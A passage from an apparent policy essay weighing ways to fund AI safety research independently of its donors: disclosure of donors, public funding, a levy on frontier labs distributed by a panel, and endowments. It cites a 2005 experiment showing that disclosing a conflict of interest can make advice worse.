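Disclosure helps outsiders allow for such choices. Corporate grants are hard to trace without detailed tax data, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, but agencies could ask every organisation that comments on a rule to name recent donors with a stake in it. Even then, readers may not know how much to discount what they read. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers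 who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the guessers didn't discount it enough. Redwood's funding was already public, but knowing about it doesn't tell readers whether to trust the inquiry.

Public money would free researchers from donors but make them depend on politicians. Berger points out that government safety institutes have also struggled to keep staff. A legislature could instead impose a levy on frontier labs and let an independent panel distribute the money. Britain's financial regulator already gets its funding from compulsory fees on the firms it oversees. Labs would pay for scrutiny without choosing who does it, though they would have a new reason to lobby over the panel's membership.

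An endowment gives a nonprofit the most freedom. At a spending rate of 4% a year, an institute that costs $20m a year needs $500m, about three times Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Few groups could hope to raise that much. If the endowment were in Anthropic or OpenAI shares, the conflict of interest would remain until the institute sold them. The donor would also choose the first trustees, and if they had poor judgement, no later funder could correct them by withholding money.
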